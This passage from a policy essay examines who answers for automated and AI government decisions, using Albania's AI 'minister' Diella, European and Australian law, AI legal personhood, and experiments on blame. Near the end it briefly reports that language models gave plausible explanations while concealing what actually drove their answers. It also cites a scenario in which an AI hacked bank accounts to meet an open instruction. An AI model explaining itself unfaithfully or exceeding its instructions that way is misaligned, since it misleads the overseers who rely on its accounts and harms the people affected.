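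The Italian ministry lost because it had assumed that the algorithm's operations were lawful and had not shown how they worked. The teachers did not have to find the bug, because it was enough that nobody could understand how the ministry had allocated the posts. This is a great help to citizens, who seldom have the means to examine a program. Pintarich, by contrast, lost because of what had happened in an official's mind.

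The ruling is less clear about the human's role. In one passage the judges encourage procedures in which a computer leads "directly" to the final decision, and in another they require a person who can validate or reject it. The two passages are compatible if the person only has to be available to review the result, but the requirement would be worthless if that person never did so.

Italy has since written these conditions into its procurement law. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code encourages contracting authorities to automate their work, including with AI. It requires the resulting decisions to be knowable and comprehensible, to include a human contribution and to be free of algorithmic discrimination. Authorities must also secure access to the source code when they buy such systems. An Italian construction firm that lost a tender because of a program's score could rely on this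 article.

### Australian laws that name an official

Parliaments can avoid the question about mental processes by passing a deeming provision, a clause that treats something as true in law whether or not it is. Since 2001, section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act has allowed the Secretary of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the Secretary's. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of Australian legislation that authorises automated decisions, in fields such as migration, aged care and veterans' benefits. Only some contain safeguards.

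Section 6A was already in force when Robodebt began, but it could not make the scheme lawful. A deeming provision lets a program do only what the Secretary could have done, and the Secretary had no power to raise a debt from averaged income alone. Such a provision does settle who made the decision. If one had covered the waiver of tax interest, Celantano's state of mind would have mattered much less, although the tax office might still have argued that its program had only filled in a letter.

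The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, gives its current advice to departments that want a new provision of this kind in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). Under the note, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. The bill must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually the minister or the head of the agency. The note then allows the nominee to be an organisation with legal personality, although that is not a natural person. The drafters warn against automating matters of judgement, such as whether someone is "a fit and proper person" to hold a licence, because a program may apply fixed criteria to a case that deserves individual attention.

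Nominating a person makes it clear who is responsible, but that person may have no way to correct the result. For about a year, an automated tool has determined how much home care funding older Australians receive. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that assessors who meet the applicants have been unable to change the tool's results, even when they think them wrong. On 26 October 2026, the federal Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee wants the law changed immediately to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

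The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. The government accepted this and held a consultation that closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026 it again announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

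Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and a power to override them, along with a right to quick review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). On the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) recorded no vote on the bill at its introduction. Bills from independent members rarely become law without government support.

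A modest reform that has already passed will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, as HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains. This will help people learn that a program may be involved, but a privacy policy does not explain why a particular person lost a benefit.

### Germany's restriction to cases without discretion

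Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue some administrative acts entirely by automatic means. An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for payment. The authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement, and another legal provision must allow the automation, so a legislature has to approve each use.

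Germany's rule differs considerably from Italy's. A program may calculate a fee from a vehicle's weight, because there is one correct answer, but it may not decide alone whether a restaurant owner is reliable enough to keep a licence, however well the decision is explained. The restriction protects people with unusual cases from rigid treatment, but it also rules out automation where a program might be more consistent than tired officials. Its practical effect depends heavily on how the law classifies a question. Germany awards most public contracts through private law, so section 35a does not directly govern tenders, but scoring the quality of a building design would plainly involve judgement.

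German law also requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider relevant facts that a person has put forward and the automated process would miss. Tax returns have a field for such facts, and any return with an entry there goes to a human official. Citizens have less protection when it comes to reasons, because Section 39 excuses an authority from giving reasons for acts it issues with the help of automatic equipment if the circumstances do not call for them. A person who challenges the act sues the public body whose authority issued it, whether or not a human took part.

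### Article 22 and the meaning of a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. Governments mainly use the last exception.

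In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an authority to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the program recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the likelihood that people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score, and it argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have owed her a proper explanation. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have been free to keep its method secret.

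A government agency that scores people for other departments could be in SCHUFA's position. If officials nearly always follow its score, their signatures do not take the score outside Article 22. The Court did not say how strongly an official must draw on the score for Article 22 to apply, so cases where officials depart from the recommendation one time in ten, for example, are open to dispute.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court explained what people may learn about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how a change in her data would have altered the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If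 the scoring company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh her interests against the company's. The Italian judges had gone further, giving a supplier's secrecy no weight when public power was involved.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only human beings, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of tenders. If a program rejected a bid, a self-employed electrician who had submitted it could invoke the article, but a limited company with the same bid could not.

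### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, whereas the Australian assessors had the training but not the authority.

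These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

The Act does not list the scoring of tenders as a high-risk use, though some press reports about Diella treat it as one. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and the courts, but not public procurement. The closest entry concerns systems that public authorities use to decide whether "natural persons" qualify for essential benefits and services. A contract to build a road is not a benefit of that kind, and the bidder is usually a company. The Commission can add uses to the annex, but only within the areas already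 listed, so the EU's legislators would probably have to amend the Act to include procurement. In any case, Albania is not yet a member state.

A bidder therefore loses little if the AI Act doesn't apply, provided that ordinary procurement law does. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, an authority has 15 days from a written request to tell a losing bidder why it rejected the bid. The duty applies whatever tool the authority used. It is also older and more specific than anything in the AI Act, which lets people demand an explanation only if the system is on the high-risk list.

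### Who gives reasons and whom to sue

These approaches differ mostly in who has to explain the program's output and how good the explanation must be, but none of them makes the program the defendant.

| Approach | Who gives reasons | Defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Carltona principle | The minister's department | The minister |
| Mental-process test in Pintarich's case | Nobody for the automated letter, if it is not a decision; the agency for any later decision | The agency, but the citizen may have no decision to enforce |
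| Italian conditions | The body with the legal power, which must explain the algorithm as a legal rule | That body |
| Australian deeming provisions | The nominated minister or official, in practice through the agency | The nominated person or the agency |
| Section 35a in Germany | The issuing authority, with exceptions for automated acts | The public body behind that authority |
| Article 22 | Whoever controls the data processing, which may include the producer of a score | That organisation |
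| AI Act | The organisation using a listed high-risk system, once the duties apply | No new defendant for the decision itself; regulators can fine providers and users |

A losing bidder can easily identify the defendant, which is nearly always the contracting authority. Getting a real explanation from the authority is harder, because it may know no more about the software than the bidder does. In the Italian courts, the authority loses if it cannot explain the result. A deeming provision alone gives the bidder someone to name in the claim, but that person may never have seen the program.

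## Could the AI answer in its own right? Legal personality

Italian judges, Australian drafters and the EU's data protection rules all make a human being or an organisation answer for a program's output. A more radical solution is to make the AI system a legal person, so that a losing bidder could sue it directly. Albania's Constitutional Court found that Diella has no legal capacity, but legislators could try to change that, because the law has never reserved legal personality for human beings. Even then, the bidder probably wouldn't gain anything.

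### Rights and duties in a bundle

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) points out a difficulty with the traditional view that anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. Laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, yet American courts refuse to treat animals as persons. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki therefore describes personality as a bundle that includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being liable for harm, with no single item essential. A baby can inherit money and sue through a guardian, but nobody can prosecute it. American courts held enslaved people criminally liable while generally denying that they were persons, so the law can also impose duties without giving much protection in return.

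Legislators can assign the rights and duties of legal personality separately. A company can own a factory and pay a fine, but it cannot vote. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor. In both cases humans do all the acting, with directors signing the company's contracts and two guardians speaking for the river.

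### The corporation sole

English law has a kind of legal person that is much closer to a public office, the corporation sole. It is an office that is a legal person in its own right, separate from the human who holds it. The idea developed in the Church, where it let a parish's land pass from one rector to the next instead of to the dead rector's family. Many British secretaries of state are corporations sole today, and so are chief constables, who run the police forces of England and Wales.

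Suppose a police officer wrongfully injures a bystander, who sues the chief constable. If the chief constable retires before the trial, the claim continues against the successor, even though the successor had nothing to do with the injury. The bystander therefore has a defendant whoever holds the office, and the police budget pays any damages.

Parliament could make "the Minister for Artificial Intelligence" a corporation sole with a bank account and the capacity to be sued. The legal person would then be the office, and the software would still need some legal basis for acting on its behalf. An office needs a holder to instruct lawyers and decide whether to settle claims. When the post is vacant, the law has to supply a substitute, as when a deputy stands in for a chief constable. In 1900 the legal historian F. W. Maitland mocked the old Church rules for handling vacancies badly. When a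 rector died, nobody could say who owned the land until the next one took over, and lawyers could only call the ownership "in abeyance".

If a program held the office, the post would in effect be vacant unless a statute let the program act for the office. Even with such a statute, someone at an agency like AKSHI would have to configure the program and could change its decisions. That person would hold much of the minister's power without having been appointed minister. Albania would also gain little from the arrangement, since its ministries are already legal persons that a bidder can sue.

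### "Electronic persons" in the European Parliament

The best-known proposal to make machines legal persons is in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017 that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The Parliament worried about responsibility gaps, for example when a robot learns from experience and does something that neither its manufacturer nor its owner could have foreseen.

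Paragraph 59 listed six options for the Commission to study. They included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register showing which fund covered each robot. The sixth was to eventually create a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The proposal was more tentative than its fame suggests. Another paragraph stated that, at least for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The annex, which outlined the new law, included insurance and a fund but not electronic persons. The resolution was also about compensation for damage, so it offered no model for a machine that exercises public power.

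In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics criticized the idea in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued against each of the available legal models. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity. A robot with the status of a company would need human beings to represent and direct it, and a trust would need a human being to manage it. The objections about companies and trusts apply equally to a corporation sole with a program as its holder.

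The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In 2019 an expert group it had set up concluded that they were unnecessary, because the law could attribute harm to existing people and organisations. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and asked for new liability rules that would start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

The EU has since extended its rules on defective products to software, and member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. A construction firm that lost a tender could not claim compensation under them, because they cover only individuals, for harms such as injury and damaged property.

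### American bans and a Saudi citizen

Several American states have passed laws to rule out legal personality for AI. Under Idaho's 2022 law, AI, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects, among other things. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

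AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts North Dakota as a fourth state with a ban. Liebman disagrees, with good reason. The state legislature removed the prohibition from the bill before passing it in 2023, leaving a general definition of "person".

Other states are considering similar measures. AI Frontiers counted bills in 12 states between 2022 and September 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but AI Frontiers did not list it among the enacted laws in September. Later that month a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

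The sponsors' motives differ widely. Ohio's sponsor has cited the doctrine that God made only humans in his image. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mention attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office, although the candidate Wyoming officials accepted was Victor Miller, a human. The most practical reason came from Oklahoma's sponsor, who wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

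The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) accepts that last concern but objects that the laws never expire and require no review as the science develops. It suggests that legislatures should have to renew them after ten years. In Utah, an animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has challenged the state's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

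These laws change little for AI office-holding. AI systems had no legal personality in the United States before they passed, and a title alone does not confer it. A governor of Utah could probably still call a chatbot a commissioner, as long as the title carried no rights or powers.

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The announcement brought the conference a great deal of publicity. Critics pointed out that Sophia had appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. Saudi Arabia did not explain in the announcement which rights or duties came with the citizenship, and nothing in it would have helped someone the robot had injured.

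### Would anyone gain a better defendant?

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. He imagined a gradual change in which a human trustee first takes advice from a program and later signs whatever it recommends. Eventually someone setting up a trust decides to do without the human, because a human charges a fee and might steal the money. Rama made much the same argument for Diella.

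One objection is that an AI trustee could not repay money it had lost. Solum answered that it could carry insurance, though insurance would not deal with punishment. A trust is also an unusually favourable case, because the trustee owes duties to a few named people and most of the possible harm is financial. A minister's mistakes can affect anyone in the country, and many cause harm that is hard to value in money.

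The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied to the European Parliament in 2017. They agreed that a legislature could make robots legal persons, but they distinguished the duties a legal person has on paper from those anyone can enforce. They feared that the law might create persons that had no money to meet their duties, or that had money but couldn't be held to account. A company could then assign its riskiest work to a robot with no money. Bryson still opposes the idea in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

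Governments have avoided liability through a separate legal person before. A group of states set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. When its creditors sued the member states, Britain's House of Lords held that only the Council was liable, because it was a separate legal person. The states later paid part of the debt in a settlement. A government that made its AI minister a legal person could try the same defence if a losing bidder sued.

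Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the best case for limited legal personality for AI in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give AI systems, and set aside whether those systems are conscious. Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with distant shipowners, and maritime law lets them arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money or its registration. They call this "sanctionability without suffrage", since the agent could be liable without having a vote.

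The argument is convincing for agents without owners, but it doesn't carry over to an AI minister, because the government that installed it is easy to find and has plenty of money. Leibo and colleagues also worry that owners will avoid liability by saying they did not control what their agent did. A contracting authority should not be able to use that excuse, because it is responsible for its own decision whatever tool it used.

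They mention Albania's AI minister, Diella, as a sign that people expect machines to have fewer compromising relationships than officials do. But they observe that people accept a judge's rulings partly because they can appeal and because the judge can be held responsible for misconduct. Giving Diella legal personality would not create a right of appeal, which bidders in Albania already have.

### What a sanction would do

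Suppose Albania changed its law to make Diella a legal person with the power to award contracts and €1 million in its own account. Suppose Diella then unlawfully excluded a firm, which could prove it lost €3 million as a result. If the firm could sue only Diella, it would recover a third of its loss. Under the existing arrangement it could have claimed the full amount from the contracting authority, so the reform would have given the state limited liability. Legislators could avoid this by making the authority pay whatever Diella could not. But then a sensible firm would sue the authority directly, and Diella's account would serve no purpose.

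Sanctions intended to punish do no better. The table assumes that the AI minister is a legal person with public money in its account.

| Sanction | Effect on a human minister | Effect on the AI minister | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Loses personal savings | The balance in its account falls | Taxpayers, who funded the account |
| Dismissal | Loses a salary, status and perhaps a career | It loses the title but may go on doing the same work | Almost nobody, though the Prime Minister may be embarrassed |
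| Disqualification | Cannot return to office for a set period | A copy can return under another name | Taxpayers, if the state has to buy a new system |
| Deletion | No equivalent | It stops running | People who relied on the service, and investigators who needed the evidence |

Disqualification is especially easy to avoid. Leibo and colleagues admit that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another to escape its debts. They propose registers and deposits to make this harder. Even so, a ban on Diella might not stop the Albanian government from using the same language model in Gjon, the second assistant Rama has announced.

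AI Frontiers offers a better argument for punishing AI systems, which is that fines influence companies even though companies are not conscious either. It concedes that punishing companies works through people, such as directors who fear prison and shareholders who dislike losing money. But an advanced AI agent might need money or computing power to pursue its own goals, and the threat of losing those resources could give it a reason to obey the law, even if it felt nothing.

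Some future agents may value their budgets enough to be deterred by a fine, but that would be a bad quality in a minister. Rama promised tenders free of corruption, and a machine is appealing because it has no use for a bribe. A program that valued its budget would also value a larger one, which a dishonest bidder could offer.

Insurance would help the excluded firm more than legal personality would. A policy could cover the whole €3 million, with the government paying the premium. To set that premium, an insurer would want to know how often Diella made mistakes, so the government might finally have to measure this. None of this requires Diella to be a legal person, just as motor insurance, which the European Parliament took as its model, does not require a car to be one.

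A compensation fund could pay firms whose losses no policy covered. This would be useful if the responsible authority had no money, but a state can usually pay. Neither a fund nor an insurer would tell a firm why Diella had rejected its bid. Officials might also become less careful if somebody else paid for their mistakes, unless the premium rose after each claim and came out of their department's budget. Insurance can therefore help compensate firms, but somebody else still has to explain the decision and face any punishment.

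### Why a minister needs more than personality

Even in private business, the law often requires a human being. A British company may appoint another company as a director, but at least one director must be a natural person. Only an individual can act as an insolvency practitioner, the professional who takes over a failed company. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, but Parliament evidently thought that some jobs needed a human being whom a court or regulator could deal with directly.

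The conditions for ministers are stricter. Even if Albania followed the Saudi example and declared Diella a citizen, the software would not reach the minimum age of 18, counting from its launch, until January 2043. Albania could amend its Constitution to remove these conditions, but that requires the votes of two thirds of all deputies, more than the Socialists have. A good reason to keep the conditions is that human ministers have to live under the laws they make, even after they leave office.

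Ministers who take an oath stake their honour on a promise they may later be tempted to break. Diella could easily be made to recite an oath, since its avatar has already spoken in the Assembly, but it has no reputation of its own to lose. If the public wanted a promise that the system would treat bidders fairly, it would be better to ask the people who configure it to swear the oath.

Parliamentary confidence is the hardest requirement to meet, because deputies need answers they can trust. An AI minister could answer at any hour and more fluently than most politicians, but its explanations of its own decisions might be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for the next question even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible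 justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Later studies found similar omissions in newer models.

Deputies who wanted to know why Diella had favoured a bidder would need its records and testimony from the engineers who set it up. A vote of no confidence in Diella would achieve little, because it would take away the title but leave the people who chose the system, wrote its instructions and signed its decisions in their jobs.

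## Does giving an AI a title reduce the blame on people?

Some of Diella's critics suspect that its title is meant to protect the people who chose it, configured it or rely on it. They complain that giving an AI system a public title makes the people behind its decisions less accountable than if they used the same system without one. This could be called the dilution claim.

The comparison with the same untitled system matters, because much of the case against Diella is really a case against letting software handle tenders at all. A program can hide a rigged criterion whatever anyone calls it. The title does harm of its own only if it changes something further, and it might change any of these:

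- **Who is legally responsible.** The evidence for this would be in decrees, statutes and judgments.
- **Whom the public blames.** Researchers would have to compare people's reactions to the same failure with and without the title.
- **How officials behave.** The evidence would be officials who took less care, or more bribes, because they expected the title to protect them.

Giving an AI a title may make officials careless even if voters still blame them, because the officials may wrongly believe that voters will blame the machine.

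### The critics and the decrees

In Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025), the French computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argued that if machines take public decisions, "there is no longer accountability". A politician takes responsibility, he said, whereas the idea behind Diella, the AI minister, is that the machine is perfect and nobody can go against it. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked parliament who would control Diella. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi feared that a corrupt system would feed it manipulated data, and that it would then "merely legitimize old corruption with new software".

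Artan Fuga, a professor of communications quoted in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), thought Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of the government's programme and legitimacy. The parliamentary session of September 2025, which ended without the usual debate, supports his view. His objection is also the one most clearly about the title, since deputies probably would not have disrupted the session over an AI system that was only called a help desk.

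Rama's defenders can reply that the decrees name one person, the prime minister himself, as responsible for Diella, which makes responsibility clearer than in an ordinary ministry. When a ministry fails, people may blame the minister, a deputy, the head of an agency or the prime minister who appointed them. A prime minister in trouble can often deflect blame by firing a minister, but firing Diella would satisfy hardly anyone.

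This reply and the Constitutional Court's finding that Diella holds no public power together nearly refute the legal version of the claim in Albania. But the reply has limits. Although Rama answers for Diella's "establishment and functioning", a firm that has lost a tender still has to deal with the official who signed the rejection. Rama is also the member of the government who is hardest for parliament to remove. The legal version is more plausible in Kazakhstan, where SKAI, if its vote counts, holds one of eight votes on a board and can never owe damages for how it votes.

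### Why blame might go missing

The oldest explanation, the problem of many hands, was developed to describe human officials. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named it in 1980, argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, each should still be judged by what they contributed and what they knew. Diella's title adds a name to the list of contributors but does not remove any of the people already on it.

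The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a harder problem, which he called the responsibility gap. People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine because the operator controls it, but that reason no longer applies if the machine has learned to do something nobody could have predicted. If Diella learned on its own to mark down bids from firms that had changed their names, then on Matthias's view there might be no one to blame.

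Several philosophers disagree. *Who is responsible?* (2025) summarises Fabio Tollon's argument that AI systems do not erode people's ability to attribute responsibility. Maximilian Kiener describes the opposite difficulty, a "responsibility abundance" in which so many people qualify for blame that it is hard to choose among them. One can also object that officials who cannot predict what a program will do still control whether to use it for tenders, and should answer for relying on an unpredictable program when people's livelihoods are at stake. This seems right for governments, which usually have time to test software first. Moreover, Robodebt ran on arithmetic that anyone could predict, yet ministers and officials still passed responsibility back and forth for years.

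The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects blame to fall on the wrong person. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely have prevented, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In an Albanian tender, the official who signed off on Diella's score would be in the safety driver's position.

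Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, explains why leaders might welcome such arrangements. In *The Blame Game* (2011), he sorts the ways politicians and officials avoid blame into three groups. They can manage the presentation, for example by changing the subject, hand the risky work to another body so that it takes the criticism, or adopt fixed procedures that leave no visible choice to criticise. An AI minister could serve all three purposes, and Fuga complains that it has already helped manage the presentation. Hood's theory suggests a possible motive for Rama, but whether the method would work depends on how the public reacts.

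### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

The best-known evidence that blame weakens comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues. In their main experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Half learned that a human recruiter had given women lower ratings, and half that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the recruiter and 61 for the algorithm. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. In a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, the gap was 0.26.

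The researchers had first tested 240 people and found no significant difference, then enlarged the sample, which can make a chance finding more likely. But they also ran five replications, which covered race and age as well as sex, and found less outrage at the algorithm in all of them.

People were less angry mainly because they did not think a program could be prejudiced. When participants in another experiment learned that a company known for treating women badly had written the program, they were as outraged as they were at the human recruiter. Readers might well react the same way if a newspaper reported one of Diella's errors alongside the bid-rigging accusations against AKSHI's managers.

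Anger at an act is also different from anger at whoever is in charge. When Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company itself, the scores did not differ significantly (64.5 after discrimination by the algorithm and 60.2 after discrimination by the human). In a further experiment on blame and punishment, the company fared slightly better if it had used an algorithm. The widest gap was in legal liability. When 225 men rated whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination, the average ratings were 49 for the algorithm and 67 for the human (d = 0.61). They may have applied the legal test sensibly, since a faulty program is weaker evidence of intent than a sexist recruiter. A bidder's complaint in Albania, however, does not usually depend on anyone's intent.

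Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with real money at a German university. Each of the 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for about half of them and an algorithm with the same error rate for the rest. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's earnings by up to €4.

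After a bad result, choosers who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30 on average, while those in the same group who had relied on their own work received €0.85 (p = 0.041). Among those with a human delegate, the figures were €0.83 and €0.73, not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment. The evidence for this is thin, because the 45-cent advantage of using a machine was not significantly larger than the 10-cent advantage of using a person (p is about 0.2, by a rough calculation from the published figures).

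### Experiments about public authorities

Diella belongs to a government, so experiments about public bodies are more relevant, but their results conflict. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims deservingness* (2024) tested how 1,098 Chinese citizens responded to administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less if AI had made the error or helped an official make it. This result supports the critics, at least in a country where voters cannot remove the government.

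*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found no such reduction in blame among 2,483 participants in the Netherlands, who held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. The sample was more than twice as large, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. But the Dutch may have learned from the childcare benefits affair to hold organisations responsible for what their algorithms do. If so, the finding is a poor guide to countries without such a scandal.

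The Dutch participants assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when it had bought it from outside. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, with 3,600 participants, likewise found that politicians can avoid blame by contracting services out to private firms, although the original English study had not found this. If the pattern holds in Albania, a prime minister would avoid more blame by buying an AI system from a company than by having a state agency build it, but Rama could still blame the OpenAI models underlying his system.

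American respondents, by contrast, blamed a judge slightly more for a decision that followed an algorithm's advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, told 2,765 people about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge had agreed. Agreeing with the algorithm increased the blame on the judge by about 9% of the scale. The increase made no difference to whether people would vote for the judge, and it disappeared in a second experiment. Agreeing with the algorithm did not reduce the blame in either experiment.

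Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less. They did not treat blame as a fixed quantity to be divided up, as the word "dilution" suggests. Some blamed the judge more for following an algorithm, because they thought the judge had given up the duty to use independent judgement. A minister who told Parliament that the AI had decided might get the same response.

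*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in the same direction. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank employee who assessed loans with either an AI system or another person. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story did not show who was at fault. Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system (d = 0.24 to 0.71). They did so even when asked to imagine being the employee. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but they found the effect in all four.

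This is close to what Elish would predict, since the employee had done nothing that clearly deserved blame. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous than a person, meaning less free to choose, and this perception, rather than how much mind they thought it had, accounted for the shift in responsibility. Calling a system a minister might make it seem more autonomous and so reduce that shift.

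Autonomy may also explain the most extreme result. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The system had chosen a crime that the user had not mentioned. A prime minister who told an AI minister to "clean up procurement" would be giving a similarly open instruction, but he would also have a duty to supervise how the system carried it out.

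Advice seems to shift very little blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed advice to act selfishly. On a 100-point scale, they assigned 38 points of responsibility to a human adviser and 36 to an AI adviser, and they punished the person equally in both cases. The UAE's ministers would probably avoid little blame by saying that their AI adviser had recommended a policy.

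On this evidence, a government cannot count on escaping blame by using AI. People tend to be less angry at what an algorithm does, but in most of these studies they held the organisation or the official about as responsible as before, and sometimes more so. The clearest exception is China. The junior official is more likely to be blamed than the minister, because the junior official is the visible person who could have overruled the machine. However, none of these experiments had people divide the blame between a junior official and the politician who introduced the system, which is the question that would arise in Albania.

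### What people do when they can hand over the work

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the person who gives the instructions. In the first experiment, 597 people reported ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point they reported, so anyone who reported a two as a six gained four cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a machine do it, and each group gave the machine its instructions in a different way.

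| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

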